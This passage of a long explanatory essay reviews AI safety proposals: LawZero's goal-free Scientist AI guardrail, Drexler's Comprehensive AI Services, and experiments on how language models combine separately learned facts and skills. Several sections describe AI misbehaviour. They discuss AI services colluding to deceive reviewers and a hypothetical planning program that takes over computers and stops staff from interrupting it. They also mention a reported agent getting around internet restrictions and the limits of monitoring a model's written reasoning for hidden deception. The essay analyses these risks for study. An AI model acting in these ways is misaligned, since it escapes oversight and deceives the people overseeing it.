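They argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each user's conversations, so its guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

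The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence, but the number is so small because the illustration does. If one Predictor in 10,000 fails to recognise slow manipulation as harmful, it will make the same mistake with every user, and R will be at least one in 10,000. The paper accepts that a systematic error of this kind would be dangerous and argues that it should be rare, but "rare" could mean many different rates here.

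The argument for a small C is more convincing as a comparison with other methods. Reinforcement learning on results can directly reward a model for steering the world, but Scientist AI's training doesn't. Some part of the network might still develop an aim of its own. Bengio and colleagues argue that, to do harm, that part would have to misreport risks in a coordinated way, which training penalises as inaccuracy. This is a good reason to expect C to be lower than it would be with reinforcement learning, but we can't infer from it how low C would be.

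A simpler result does not use C or R. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and will then be as safe as the posterior. But the guardrail must also account for the combined effect of many answers. If it allows 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, those answers could together raise the log-odds by 10, turning a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%.

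### What LawZero has yet to test

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It states what the labelling of facts and claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. It proposes ways to look for errors in the argument, such as training many Predictors and searching those of similar accuracy for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but a search that found none could have missed them, so it would not establish the claim.

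LawZero lists one experimental study, but it was done on ordinary language models. Fornasiere, Bronzi, Kitts and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read one of several sentences, then asked which sentence had been affected. The models often answered perfectly. They could also learn to distinguish two types of disturbance, one of which developers use in training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. That possibility matters for safety, but the study provides no evidence that Scientist AI works.

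The plan has also become more demanding. In 2025, TRT World reported that LawZero would use open-source models to train its system. The formal safety argument from 2026 covers only a Predictor that does not start from an existing language model, because language models have already learned to imitate people. Its authors think adapting an existing model could still provide useful evidence.

### Putting the Predictor in a loop

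Like the planner in Tallinn's example, the Predictor could become part of an agent if somebody put it in a loop. A salesman's program might draft ten emails, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to lead to a sale, send the one most likely to succeed, and repeat this after each reply.

LawZero's paper says that its guarantees do not prevent people from using the Predictor in an agent, and it recommends putting any agency in a scaffold whose code people can inspect. This is a good answer to the worry about hidden goals, since anyone can read the code and see what the agent is for. It does less to prevent misuse, which is outside the paper's scope, because somebody with a copy of the Predictor could write their own agent loop and leave out the guardrail.

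Reading the goal may also reveal little about how the program will pursue it. The email most likely to produce a sale might be dishonest, and safety would then depend on the guardrail catching it. If the guardrail mistakenly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that proposes 1,000 harmful plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is now researching agents built on top of the Predictor. The theorem does not cover these agents, or groups of Predictors that interact.

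### Predictions that make themselves true

A forecast can change what it forecasts. If an AI that people trust publicly puts a bank's chance of failing at 5%, depositors may leave their money there, and the chance may stay at 5%. If it puts the chance at 90%, they may rush to withdraw their savings and make 90% correct. Yudkowsky's example of the patient who kills himself after reading that he will certainly die works the same way.

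Bengio and colleagues handle this by having the Predictor treat its own published answer as an action. An answer *q* is consistent if

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(publish *q*))

where "do" means that the system actually publishes *q*, whatever the reason. In the bank example, both 5% and 90% satisfy the equation. The scaffold then chooses between them using rules that people have written and checked, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. If no answer satisfies the equation, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest.

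This keeps the Predictor from choosing, but somebody still has to. Publishing 5% because it keeps the bank open is an attempt to influence events. The advantage is that people can see who made the choice and why. The scaffold can also decline to answer, which the paper assumes is the safe option. That may be wrong for a bank, since depositors could take silence as a bad sign.

Consequences could also influence training between versions. The paper allows developers to add later events to the data for a new Predictor if they treat those events as ordinary observations. But a company that sold Scientist AI would be tempted to keep whichever version customers liked best. It would then select Predictors for their effects, much as Google may do when it tests changes to Google Maps. LawZero's rules forbid this, so a commercial developer would have to give up a common way of improving its product.

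### Whether agents would outcompete it

Besides saving time, agents can run experiments and look things up. Bengio and colleagues respond that a scaffold can do this for the Predictor. The scaffold may search a database or run a simulation if that would improve the current answer, as long as training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of these searches.

They also argue that the Predictor could know as much as a base model. One can ask it how likely a particular author is to write each possible next word, so in principle it could make all the same predictions. They have not shown that current training methods would achieve this.

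Giving up training on results may be the larger drawback. Booth (2025), in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*, credits this kind of training with raising the best score on a test of real software problems from 2% to 71.7% during 2024. If LawZero trained its Predictor this way, its safety argument would no longer cover it. LawZero could add an agent trained by someone else to the scaffold, but the combined system would then have goals.

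A guardrail is easier to sell, because it doesn't have to do the agent's job better than the agent does. It would also be much faster than a human reviewer. But if it has to be as capable as the agent, checking every action could greatly increase computing costs. Companies will probably pay for these checks where mistakes would be expensive or regulators require them, and skip them elsewhere.

### How the funding compares

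At C$1.40 to the US dollar, C$300 million is about $215 million. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, which is more than 3,000 times as much.

This comparison is very loose. The $725 billion is one year's planned spending, mostly by companies that expect to earn it back, while the C$300 million is a maximum that LawZero may spend over several years. Only some of the capital spending goes towards agents, because it also pays for data centres that run search engines, advertising, other companies' software and other kinds of AI. The same computers could also run Scientist AI. However, the figure leaves out most salaries and everything other AI developers spend.

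The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much more people want agents than systems without goals, but it suggests that LawZero can't afford to match the leading developers' computing power by itself. Bengio seems to have expected this, since he told reporters in 2025 that the early work was meant to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI companies would pay to train the system at the scale of the leading models.

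## Comprehensive AI Services: general ability from separate services

LawZero is trying to build one very capable system that has no goals. Another way to get general ability without goals would be to spread it over many systems, none of which has to be general. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the fullest case for this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that separately developed systems could together perform nearly every task, including developing more systems, without forming an agent. He calls this model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

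Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, illustrates the idea by comparing the human body with machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately. Developers could separate translation from strategic planning in the same way.

### Services with limits

A service, as Drexler uses the word, is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The system typically delivers a limited result, using limited resources in a limited time. One of his main examples is translation. The program receives a text, returns it in another language and stops. It may need to know a lot about history or chemistry, but it uses this knowledge only to translate.

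He expects that improving such a program will narrow its behaviour. If developers optimise it for speed as well as quality, any computation that doesn't help with the translation counts against the program. He writes that the optimised components of a system that develops AI will likewise have no spare time for computation about world domination.

The limits matter because of instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve another goal. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out to Drexler around 1990 that a machine with the narrow goal of playing the best possible chess could pursue it by turning everything within its reach into chess-playing hardware. Drexler replies that this makes sense only if the task has no limit on time or resources. A translator that has to return a paragraph within a second would gain nothing by acquiring a data centre.

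This argument covers only bounded tasks, and people will want some unbounded tasks done too. Drexler's example is a reinforcement learning program with internet access that learns to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It might bet that some shares will fall, then crash a power grid to bring them down.

### Services that develop services

No fixed set of services covers every task, so general ability in CAIS comes from services that develop new ones. A service that trains translators could produce a Welsh translator without being able to translate Welsh and without changing its own code. Drexler divides this work into smaller services, such as interpreting a request, proposing a design, testing it, and upgrading it after people have used it. Some of these could also develop better versions of the others, so the regress is "loopy, not infinite", as Drexler puts it, and doesn't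 require an endless chain of services.

The system also has to send each request to the right service. Drexler suggests representing requests and services as vectors, or lists of numbers, arranged so that similar tasks lie close together. A common measure of how close a request *q* is to a service *k* is

cos(*q*, *k*) = (*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| |*k*|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the first number in each vector measures how much a task involves language, and the second how much it involves images. A translator is at (1, 0) and an image labeller at (0, 1). A request at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.99 with the translator and 0.11 with the labeller, so it goes to the translator. A request to describe photographs for blind people, at (0.7, 0.7), scores 0.71 with each. If the system requires at least 0.8, it passes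 the request to a service that trains something new. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers. Drexler reports that the retailer Alibaba was already using this kind of search to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

Drexler compares the services to tiles on a floor. Filling a gap takes time and money, but the new service can then handle similar requests. Even if the tiles eventually covered the whole floor, the services would not have combined spontaneously, because engineers write the software that connects them and clients supply the tasks.

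### Agency as one product among many

Drexler counts self-driving cars among the services that are agents, but he points out that they don't learn as animals do. An animal has to learn mostly from its own experience, whereas a car manufacturer can collect data from every car, train the software centrally and send all the cars the same update. A car can therefore be an agent on the road without changing itself. Pooling the data also provides more examples of rare situations. If a dangerous situation occurs once every 10 million km, a car that drives 50 km a day would encounter it about once in 550 years, but a fleet of 100,000 such cars would encounter it about once every two days.

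In section 12, Drexler argued that buyers want things like a drive home, a spacecraft design or a proof, and that none of these requires a general agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals. If he is right, the missing premise of the funding argument is false for most buyers. He still expected scientific curiosity and long-standing ambitions to produce such an agent unless people actively prevented it, and he hoped that very capable services would be available by then to contain it.

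### Designing a ferry

In section 26, Drexler describes how services could design a complex engineered system. To see how this would work, suppose that the director of a ferry company wants an electric boat for a 20 km crossing:

1. A conversational service discusses the request with her and asks about things she has not mentioned, such as wheelchair access.
2. Another service turns the discussion into a specification, say 300 passengers, a crossing of at most 40 minutes and a price of at most £15 million. She can revise these figures.
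3. A generator proposes designs, a simulator estimates how each would perform, and a scorer compares the results with the specification. This repeats many times, and useful designs go into a shared library.
4. Further services screen the best designs, and people decide whether to build one.

Suppose three designs are left. Design A costs £12 million and crosses in 38 minutes, B costs £14 million and takes 31 minutes, and C costs £15 million and takes 33 minutes. The system can drop C because B is cheaper and faster. It can't choose between A and B without knowing how much the director values saving seven minutes, so it shows her both. Drexler recommends this kind of comparison because people's preferences often can't be reduced to a single score.

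The director sets the goal, revises it when she sees the specification, and makes the final choice. The search in step 3 is goal-directed in a limited sense, since it selects designs for their scores and would select others if she lowered the price, but its goal comes from her and lasts only as long as the search. Drexler regards her involvement as part of the design work, because the purpose of the work is to find out what she wants and provide it. Her involvement also adds little delay here, since a day spent considering the options is short compared with the time it takes to build a ferry.

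The design system is close to Karnofsky's planner with the work divided between several programs, so it raises the same worry about manipulation. If developers score the conversational service by results, it may learn to exaggerate. In section 25, Drexler proposes scoring advice on the assumption that the client follows it. Let *p* be the probability that she accepts a design and *V* its value if she does:

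- score by results: *p* × *V*
- score assuming acceptance: *V*

Suppose design B is worth 10, and she has a 50% chance of accepting it if it is described honestly and a 90% chance if the description exaggerates. Exaggeration raises the first score from 5 to 9 but leaves the second at 10. The second score matches the safer reading of `predict` in Karnofsky's pseudocode, in which the program computes what will happen if people carry out the plan.

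This removes one reason for a program to manipulate its users, but Drexler accepts that competition will often favour appealing advice over good advice.

### Agency that nobody intended

In section 6.7, Drexler argues that a group of very capable AI systems need not act as a single agent, contrary to what many people had assumed. He says that there is no standard way to add up the utilities of separate agents, and that they may compete with or criticise each other. Bales's company board illustrates the point, since its members are individually consistent but make cyclic choices together. In section 6.8, Drexler adds that a client who distrusts one service can consult its competitor, which would be impossible if there were only one agent.

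This shows that services need not form an agent, but they still might. In section 6.9, Drexler calls the unintended emergence of harmful agent-like behaviour "a real concern", because evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler cognitive systems. He expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, which would give developers experience handling them. In section 11.7, he adds that components that are stable and well optimised individually can behave unexpectedly in some configurations. He thinks developers can learn to avoid those configurations, and that this will be easier than controlling a single agent that modifies itself. That is plausible if small failures resemble the large ones that are most important to prevent. In section 14.8, he says there is no bright line between agents and non-agents, and asks for more research on when coupled services could start to behave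 like an agent.

Selection might also give a collection of services something like instrumental goals. In section 19.7, Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, the biological term for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. Customers keep useful services and drop the others, so the services that survive tend to avoid breaking down. Competition between companies likewise increases the industry's computing power, even if no individual service seeks more of it.

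According to Section 19.8, such a collection is like an ecosystem or an economy and has no will. The test of changing the circumstances partly supports this claim. If a company switches off its translator, the translator does nothing to stop it. But if one supplier closes, customers turn to another, so the economy keeps producing translations despite the obstacle. This is close to what Soares means by wanting. The goal here comes from the customers and the companies, so combining the services has not produced a new one.

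Services could also collude to deceive people, which would defeat Drexler's plan to have some services check the work of others. According to section 20.3, collusion is easier among a few similar systems with shared histories, and harder among many different ones if a single defector can stop it. Suppose a harmful design passes only if ten reviewers all approve it, and each has a 50% chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the design passes about once in 1,000 attempts. If the reviewers are identical copies that always agree, it passes half the time. Adding reviewers therefore helps little unless developers keep them different.

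### Would an integrated agent work better?

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees that AI services will surpass people in many ways before any single general system does. But he thinks Drexler underestimates how far the services will converge into something like one goal-directed agent. If so, CAIS might describe the early stages of AI development well, but not the period when AI becomes truly dangerous. In the version on his blog, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo says he changed his summary of the model after Drexler commented on drafts, but remained sceptical about many of the conclusions.

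This convergence could happen in a shoe company that uses separate services for market research, design and advertising. At first the owner gives each service its own target. When the advertising service promotes shoes that the factory can't make in time, the owner connects the services and trains them together to increase profit. They are now one system with a broad goal, which the owner supplied.

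Drexler doubts that this kind of training would extend to every task. In section 17, he argues that nobody has a good reason to train one undifferentiated network for both witty conversation and skilful driving. Section 38 compares AI systems with companies, where chemists and accountants can learn separately because their subjects hardly overlap. The comparison supports separate learning better than it supports an absence of goals, since a company of specialists can still pursue profit.

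He also cites a translation network in which a managing component sends each fragment of text to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts specialised during training without being assigned subjects. This supports his view that division of labour is useful, but it is only weak evidence for developing abilities separately, because the developers trained the experts together inside one system.

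Rohin Shah, who wrote a summary of Drexler's report, thought unified agents seemed to work better. He also predicted that if researchers found a single learning algorithm that worked for everything, somebody would use it to build a general agent, because services would not yet have captured all the economic benefits. Integration may also reduce the number of errors passed between systems. If ten services work in sequence and each has a 95% chance of passing on a correct result, the final result is correct only about 60% of the time. A system that retains the original request might detect a mistake partway through, though a separate checking service might too.

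In Section 13.3, Drexler answers the claim that agents could do more than services. He argues that the "comprehensive" in CAIS covers everything that the "general" in general intelligence does, so anyone who thinks an agent could offer further services has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. This is true by definition if the services are comprehensive, but it does not show that people could assemble them, or that they would be as cheap and reliable as an agent. To support those claims, Drexler relies mainly on how engineers already build complex software.

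Alexander was unsure whether developers could separate agency from general reasoning. A system that plans a defence against nuclear attack, for example, has few past cases to learn from and may need something like common sense. Drexler regards broad reasoning as another service, but developers might have to produce it by training systems in simulated worlds, which could accidentally turn those systems into agents. In Section 7 of his report, Drexler argues that human-like skills need not come with human-like goals, although he grants that this training carries special risks. Alexander also wondered whether intelligence eventually depends on choosing what to look at and which questions to pursue, as Gwern had argued.

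Alexander expected pressure to build agents if services are less effective, and he did not understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler comes closest to explaining why in Section 27. He accepts that people will hand over fast decisions, as in trading and missile defence, but thinks they can keep control of strategy, because a system that could make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options. This works well for a few large decisions but is less convincing when a strategy requires thousands of small ones, as in McCluskey's example of a growing pizza company.

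### The revision for language models

OpenAI published its first GPT-2 paper a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023, after GPT-4's release, Drexler reviewed most of the report and noted what had changed. He thought his general account of how people develop and organise AI still fitted well. But he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and a single language model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt the same model to many narrow jobs with further training or a prompt.

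He also conceded some points to his critics. He had argued that putting every ability into one agent would only hide the complexity, but he now thought language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened this argument. General agents looked easier to build than he had supposed, and he thought people would probably build them. A model that can play many characters can also play one that seeks power. But language models had learned a great deal about the world without acting in it, which made him less worried about training in simulated environments. This partly answers Alexander's question about how developers would obtain common sense.

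Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a group of task-focused ones. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models. Such a service is called an orchestrator, a program or model that divides a task and assigns the pieces to other systems. He thought these services would eventually do the same work as a general agent that follows human intentions, but would be easier for people to inspect and correct.

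### How well the predictions have held up

The AI products of 2025 and 2026 fit CAIS in that software joins their separate parts. A coding product, for example, typically connects a language model to a search tool, a program that runs tests and another that enforces permissions. Developers usually train a model centrally and give the same version to many customers, as in Drexler's example of the cars. Later work on "patchwork AGI" extends his model to networks of specialised agents.

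The prediction that components would be narrow has fared worst. In section 38.5, Drexler found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the whole of human knowledge. A typical developer now builds most of its products on a single general model, and when an orchestrator divides a task, the specialists are often copies of that model with different instructions. Because the model's abilities were trained together, a product that looks like an assembly of specialists may tell us little about whether separately developed abilities can combine.

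Drexler's claim that general agents offer no compelling value is harder to judge. Companies are buying agents in growing numbers, but mostly to finish an assigned task and stop, which he would count as a service. They are not generally asking for agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals. However, the tasks have become much longer, as METR's time horizons show. A job that would take a person two days still has a limit, but an agent doing it has far more opportunity than one translating a paragraph to benefit from instrumental goals, such as getting extra computing time.

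Reliance on shared models also weakens Drexler's case that collusion is easy to prevent. If the reviewer is a copy of the agent whose work it checks, both may miss the same problem or make the same bad choice. In 2023 he pointed out that developers can make copies differ through training and prompts, and don't have to give them memory or let them communicate. But a new prompt probably changes a model much less than separate development would, and agents that work together on a long job usually need both memory and communication.

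## Skills learned separately inside one model

An ordinary language model is a poor test of whether separate abilities combine, because its training text may already contain the combination. For example, a model may be able to name the birthplace of John Lennon's wife because a sentence in its training text gave it. Researchers avoid this problem by teaching a model invented facts or skills one at a time, then testing it on problems that require several of them at once.

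### Two facts learned apart

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 married couples. For each couple they wrote two facts: the name of the first person's spouse and the city where that spouse was born. They then fine-tuned four language models on these facts, meaning they trained the models further on a relatively small set of examples. The two facts about a couple never appeared in the same document, and each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

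For 450 couples, the training data also included questions and answers that required both facts, so the models had plenty of practice combining facts. The researchers held back the combined questions about the other 243 couples for the test. Suppose Russ and Hay are one of these couples. The model has learned that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing, and the test question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

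If the model may write out its reasoning, it can answer in three steps:

1. It reads "Russ's spouse" and retrieves "Hay", as it learned to do from the first fact.
2. It writes "Hay", which then becomes part of the text it reads.
3. It reads "Hay" and retrieves "Showing", as it learned to do from the second fact.

The models generally did well at this. But when a model had to reply with only the city, it needed to retrieve both facts before writing anything, and all four models scored no better than chance. They could still answer questions about either fact alone almost perfectly.

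The order in which the facts are stored doesn't seem to explain the failure. A language model processes text through a series of layers, so if it looks up birthplaces in layer 10 but doesn't retrieve "Hay" until layer 20, the name arrives too late. But the order would be right by luck about half the time, so this problem should spoil only about half of the answers. Balesni and colleagues also tested the explanation by training one model's earlier layers on marriages and its later layers on birthplaces, and accuracy didn't improve. Training the model to represent the spouse's name internally at layer 10 didn't help either. They suspect that the model represents "Hay" one way when it is about to write the name and another way when it uses the name to look something up, and that writing the name down converts the first form into the second.

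*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier research that fits this account. Models often retrieved the connecting name correctly, but their later layers did not use it.

### When facts combine without written steps

The same models could sometimes combine new facts without writing anything down when somebody had already put those facts in the same text. Meta's Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts about a couple appeared in one training document. It also did better than chance without fine-tuning when the researchers put both facts in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other couples.

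A further experiment came closer to unaided combination. The researchers taught Llama only the first fact, for example that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on the model's original training for the second, that Martin Odersky created Scala. No document had contained both facts, and nobody had trained the model on such combinations. The model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time. If it had always combined the facts it knew, it would have answered roughly 64% of the combined questions. It answered about 20%, nearly a third of that.

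Newer models do better with facts they already know. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a test with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Without writing any reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of these two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%. Few web pages are likely to link Tesla's age at death to radon, so these models are probably combining facts rather than remembering answers.

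### Rewarding single skills and combined ones

Combining two procedures is harder than combining two facts, because the model must also apply them in the right order. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 functions that change a string of letters. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another adds the reversed string to the end. Applying them to "balloon" in that order gives "balon" and then "balonnolab", while the opposite order gives "balonolab".

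The researchers gave the functions meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model could not guess what they did. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B each function separately. They then trained copies of this model in different ways and tested them on combinations of functions that this second stage had left out:

| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
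|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | about 30% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

The model in the first row reached about 90% on single functions. If its only errors had been occasional slips on individual functions, it would have solved about 0.9³, or 73%, of the three-function problems. Instead it usually applied only one of the functions or combined them incorrectly. After reinforcement learning on pairs, it never applied just one function, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in applying individual functions. It also solved 15% of four-function problems, although the reinforcement learning had used only pairs.

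The habit of combining skills also carried over to a different task. In the game Countdown, a player uses arithmetic to reach a target from given numbers, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). Yuan and colleagues taught a model basic Countdown skills, and it solved about 17% of three-number problems. When they also rewarded it for combining string functions, its success rate rose to 35%, though none of the rewards involved Countdown. Rewarding it for single string functions instead raised the rate to only about 20%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had no Countdown skills failed completely.

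This is some of the better evidence that skills can combine spontaneously. The model got better at combining its Countdown skills even though nobody trained it to do so. However, the researchers had taught it to combine something else.

### What later experiments dispute

Other researchers agree that practising single skills is rarely enough for a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning greatly improved models' separate mathematical skills, but the models still usually failed on problems that required two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same with operations on lists and other data structures. In one combined task, the model starts with the list [1, 2, 3] and must insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. Positions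 are counted from zero, so the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3].

Training on single operations barely helped with such sequences, whereas training on sequences also improved or preserved performance on single operations. The difference was greatest when the model had to work out several branches and merge the results. On these tasks, models trained on the separate steps performed them almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the whole task soon fell to nearly zero as problems got longer. He and colleagues point out that a model working through a sequence reaches intermediate situations it may never encounter while practising single steps, and that one early mistake can make every later step wrong.

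Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to combine skills. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, agree with Yuan and colleagues that it can. Their model learned to solve symbol-rewriting problems even though they rewarded only the final answer. Before this training, it had rarely solved those problems, even when given many more attempts.

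*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) found the opposite with short programs that transform coloured grids. After reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned only on one-step programs produced no successful two-step programs. Adding 250 two-step examples that required both steps to the fine-tuning data raised success to 33.6%, counting a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts worked. Examples that could be reduced to one step taught the model almost nothing about combining steps. For instance, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model can learn that example as a single step.

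The disagreement may arise partly because the models had different success rates before training. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. Yuan and colleagues gave their model 16 attempts at each problem and skipped any problem on which every attempt failed. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of the 16 succeeds 56% of the time. If the chance is one in 10,000, this happens only about 0.16% of the time. Training can therefore greatly improve a model that already combines skills occasionally, but may not improve one that almost never does.

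Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, suggest that reinforcement learning mainly chooses between methods a model already has. They taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working either forwards or backwards, and at first it picked a method at random. Reinforcement learning then taught it to match the method to the puzzle, which raised its accuracy on harder puzzles to at least 95%. Models that knew only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%. So a reward can teach a model when to use each of its separate skills, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods appear.

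### Merging trained models

Developers can also train two copies of a model on different skills and combine the copies' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To keep this cheap, they often use low-rank adapters, or LoRAs. Instead of changing a large matrix of weights *W*, they train two thin matrices *A* and *B* and add their product to *W*. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this can mean training about 260,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A merged model then uses

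*W* + α₁*B*₁*A*₁ᵀ + α₂*B*₂*A*₂ᵀ

where α₁ and α₂ determine how much each adapter contributes.

In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) merged an adapter trained on mathematics with one trained on programming, then tested the result on word problems with awkwardly large numbers. In one problem, five pies are each cut into 425,558 pieces, and 14 pieces are left after the guests have eaten. A model can find how many were eaten by writing a short program to compute 5 × 425,558 − 14. The original model solved 5.91% of the problems. It solved 8.04% with the programming adapter alone, 14.18% with the mathematics adapter alone, and 21.11% with the two merged.

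If the adapters solved everything the original model could, they would solve at most about 16% of the problems between them. The merged model must then have solved at least 5% that neither adapter could solve alone, which suggests that it combined the two skills. However, the prompt contained eight worked examples of solving word problems with programs, so the researchers had shown the model how the skills fit together. They had also chosen which adapters to merge and used samples of both sets of training data to set α₁ and α₂ for each layer.

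Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, doubt that such results extend to harder problems. They trained one adapter on facts about who is married to whom and another on facts about where the spouses live, then merged the two and asked where a person's spouse lives. Across six models, the merged adapters answered between 1% and 8.8% of these questions correctly, even when the model could write out its reasoning. Their mathematical analysis of a very simple network suggests this happens because adding the adapters makes the network output a mixture of the two learned answers instead of using one to find the other.

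Success rose to between 73.5% and 95.1% when both adapters had also trained on written two-step reasoning about other, made-up people. Without the written steps, it fell back to 11.8% or less. Chen and colleagues had more success with examples about different relationships, such as whose child somebody is and where people study, so the adapters did not need to practise the exact combination. Merging can also make a model perform worse. One model specialised in mathematics solved 68% of a set of harder word problems by itself, but 27% or 34% with merged adapters, depending on the merging method.

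These experiments suggest that a model can combine facts unaided if it learned at least one of them during its original training, and that newer models do this more often. When a model learned the facts separately in fine-tuning, it can usually combine them only if it can write down the intermediate step. To combine procedures, models generally need either examples of combined use or a reward for it, though training on one kind of combination can help with another. Companies that reward their models for completing long tasks provide this kind of training on a large scale, so their models may combine skills in many ways that nobody planned.

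### Plans found by a search inside a tool

Combining more skills lets a search find more plans, though it does not by itself give a system a goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom identifies two places where trouble could arise when a tool searches for a solution to a problem its users have specified.

The first is the solution. He describes an experiment that used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a component that engineers would normally need. The search produced a circuit that worked as a radio receiver, picking up signals from nearby computers. It met the criterion, but engineers would not have called it an oscillator. A more powerful search could similarly find a plan that satisfies a user's request in a way the user would hate.

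The second is the search itself, as in the passage that Gwern quotes. Suppose a company asks for a stronger alloy by Friday, and a program that plans its own search rates each plan by its chance of success. Using the computers it already has gives a 30% chance. Taking over other computers raises this to 60%, and also stopping staff from interrupting raises it to 61%. A program that picks the plan with the highest chance picks the last one. Its users would call this agency, though nobody had told the program to take over computers or protect itself.

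There is good evidence for the first problem, including the radio and the program that paused *Tetris* forever. The evidence for the second is weaker. The OpenAI agent that got around restrictions on its internet access in September 2026 showed that a capable system can get past its limits, but it was already an agent with tools and a task.

The second problem also depends on what the program can consider. A search limited to legal chess moves can't find a plan to take over a computer, but a language model has been trained on text about computers as well as chess.

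### Goals learned during training

A system might also acquire a goal without anyone building a search into it, as Evan Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Like the objection to the funding argument, the paper distinguishes a system's purpose from any goal it pursues.

Training searches through possible settings of a network's weights. It might produce a network that runs a search of its own, comparing possible actions by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser. Training might favour these networks because a general method of finding good actions can take up less space than separate rules for every situation. But training selects for behaviour, so it can't select between two internal standards that lead to the same actions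 on the training examples.

An experiment with a simple video game shows how an agent might pursue a goal without comparing possible actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles on the way. Judged by its behavior when the coin was moved, the agent was pursuing a goal that its developers had not intended. But it may have done so by following learned habits such as "keep right and jump over things".

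*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner and colleagues, 2024) also reports evidence of learned search in Leela, the chess engine that Shoresh used in his simulated teams. The paper examines the network that suggests moves, without the separate search program that normally runs alongside it. While choosing a move, the network represented its likely later moves, and disturbing those representations made its choice worse. Training had therefore produced some ability to look ahead inside the network. But Leela uses this ability to win, which is what its developers trained it to do.

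The hypothesis is most worrying if one network has both an unintended goal and an internal search, and neither experiment found such a network. The game-playing agent had an unintended goal but wasn't shown to search internally, while Leela, which does something like an internal search, had no unintended goal. The insecure-code experiments that Marks and colleagues describe come closer in one respect, because they changed the goals a language model appeared to have, but a change in the character a model plays doesn't have to involve any search inside the network.

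The experiments on combining facts are also relevant to how dangerous a hidden goal could be, because a model that cannot connect Russ to Showing without writing "Hay" would struggle to make a long plan without leaving a written trace. Balesni and colleagues began by hoping that models had this limitation, since people could then monitor a model by reading its reasoning. They warn against relying on it, because the facts a model needs for deception may already be in its prompt, where models can combine them without writing out the steps. Gemini 3 Pro's results on three-step questions are another reason for caution.

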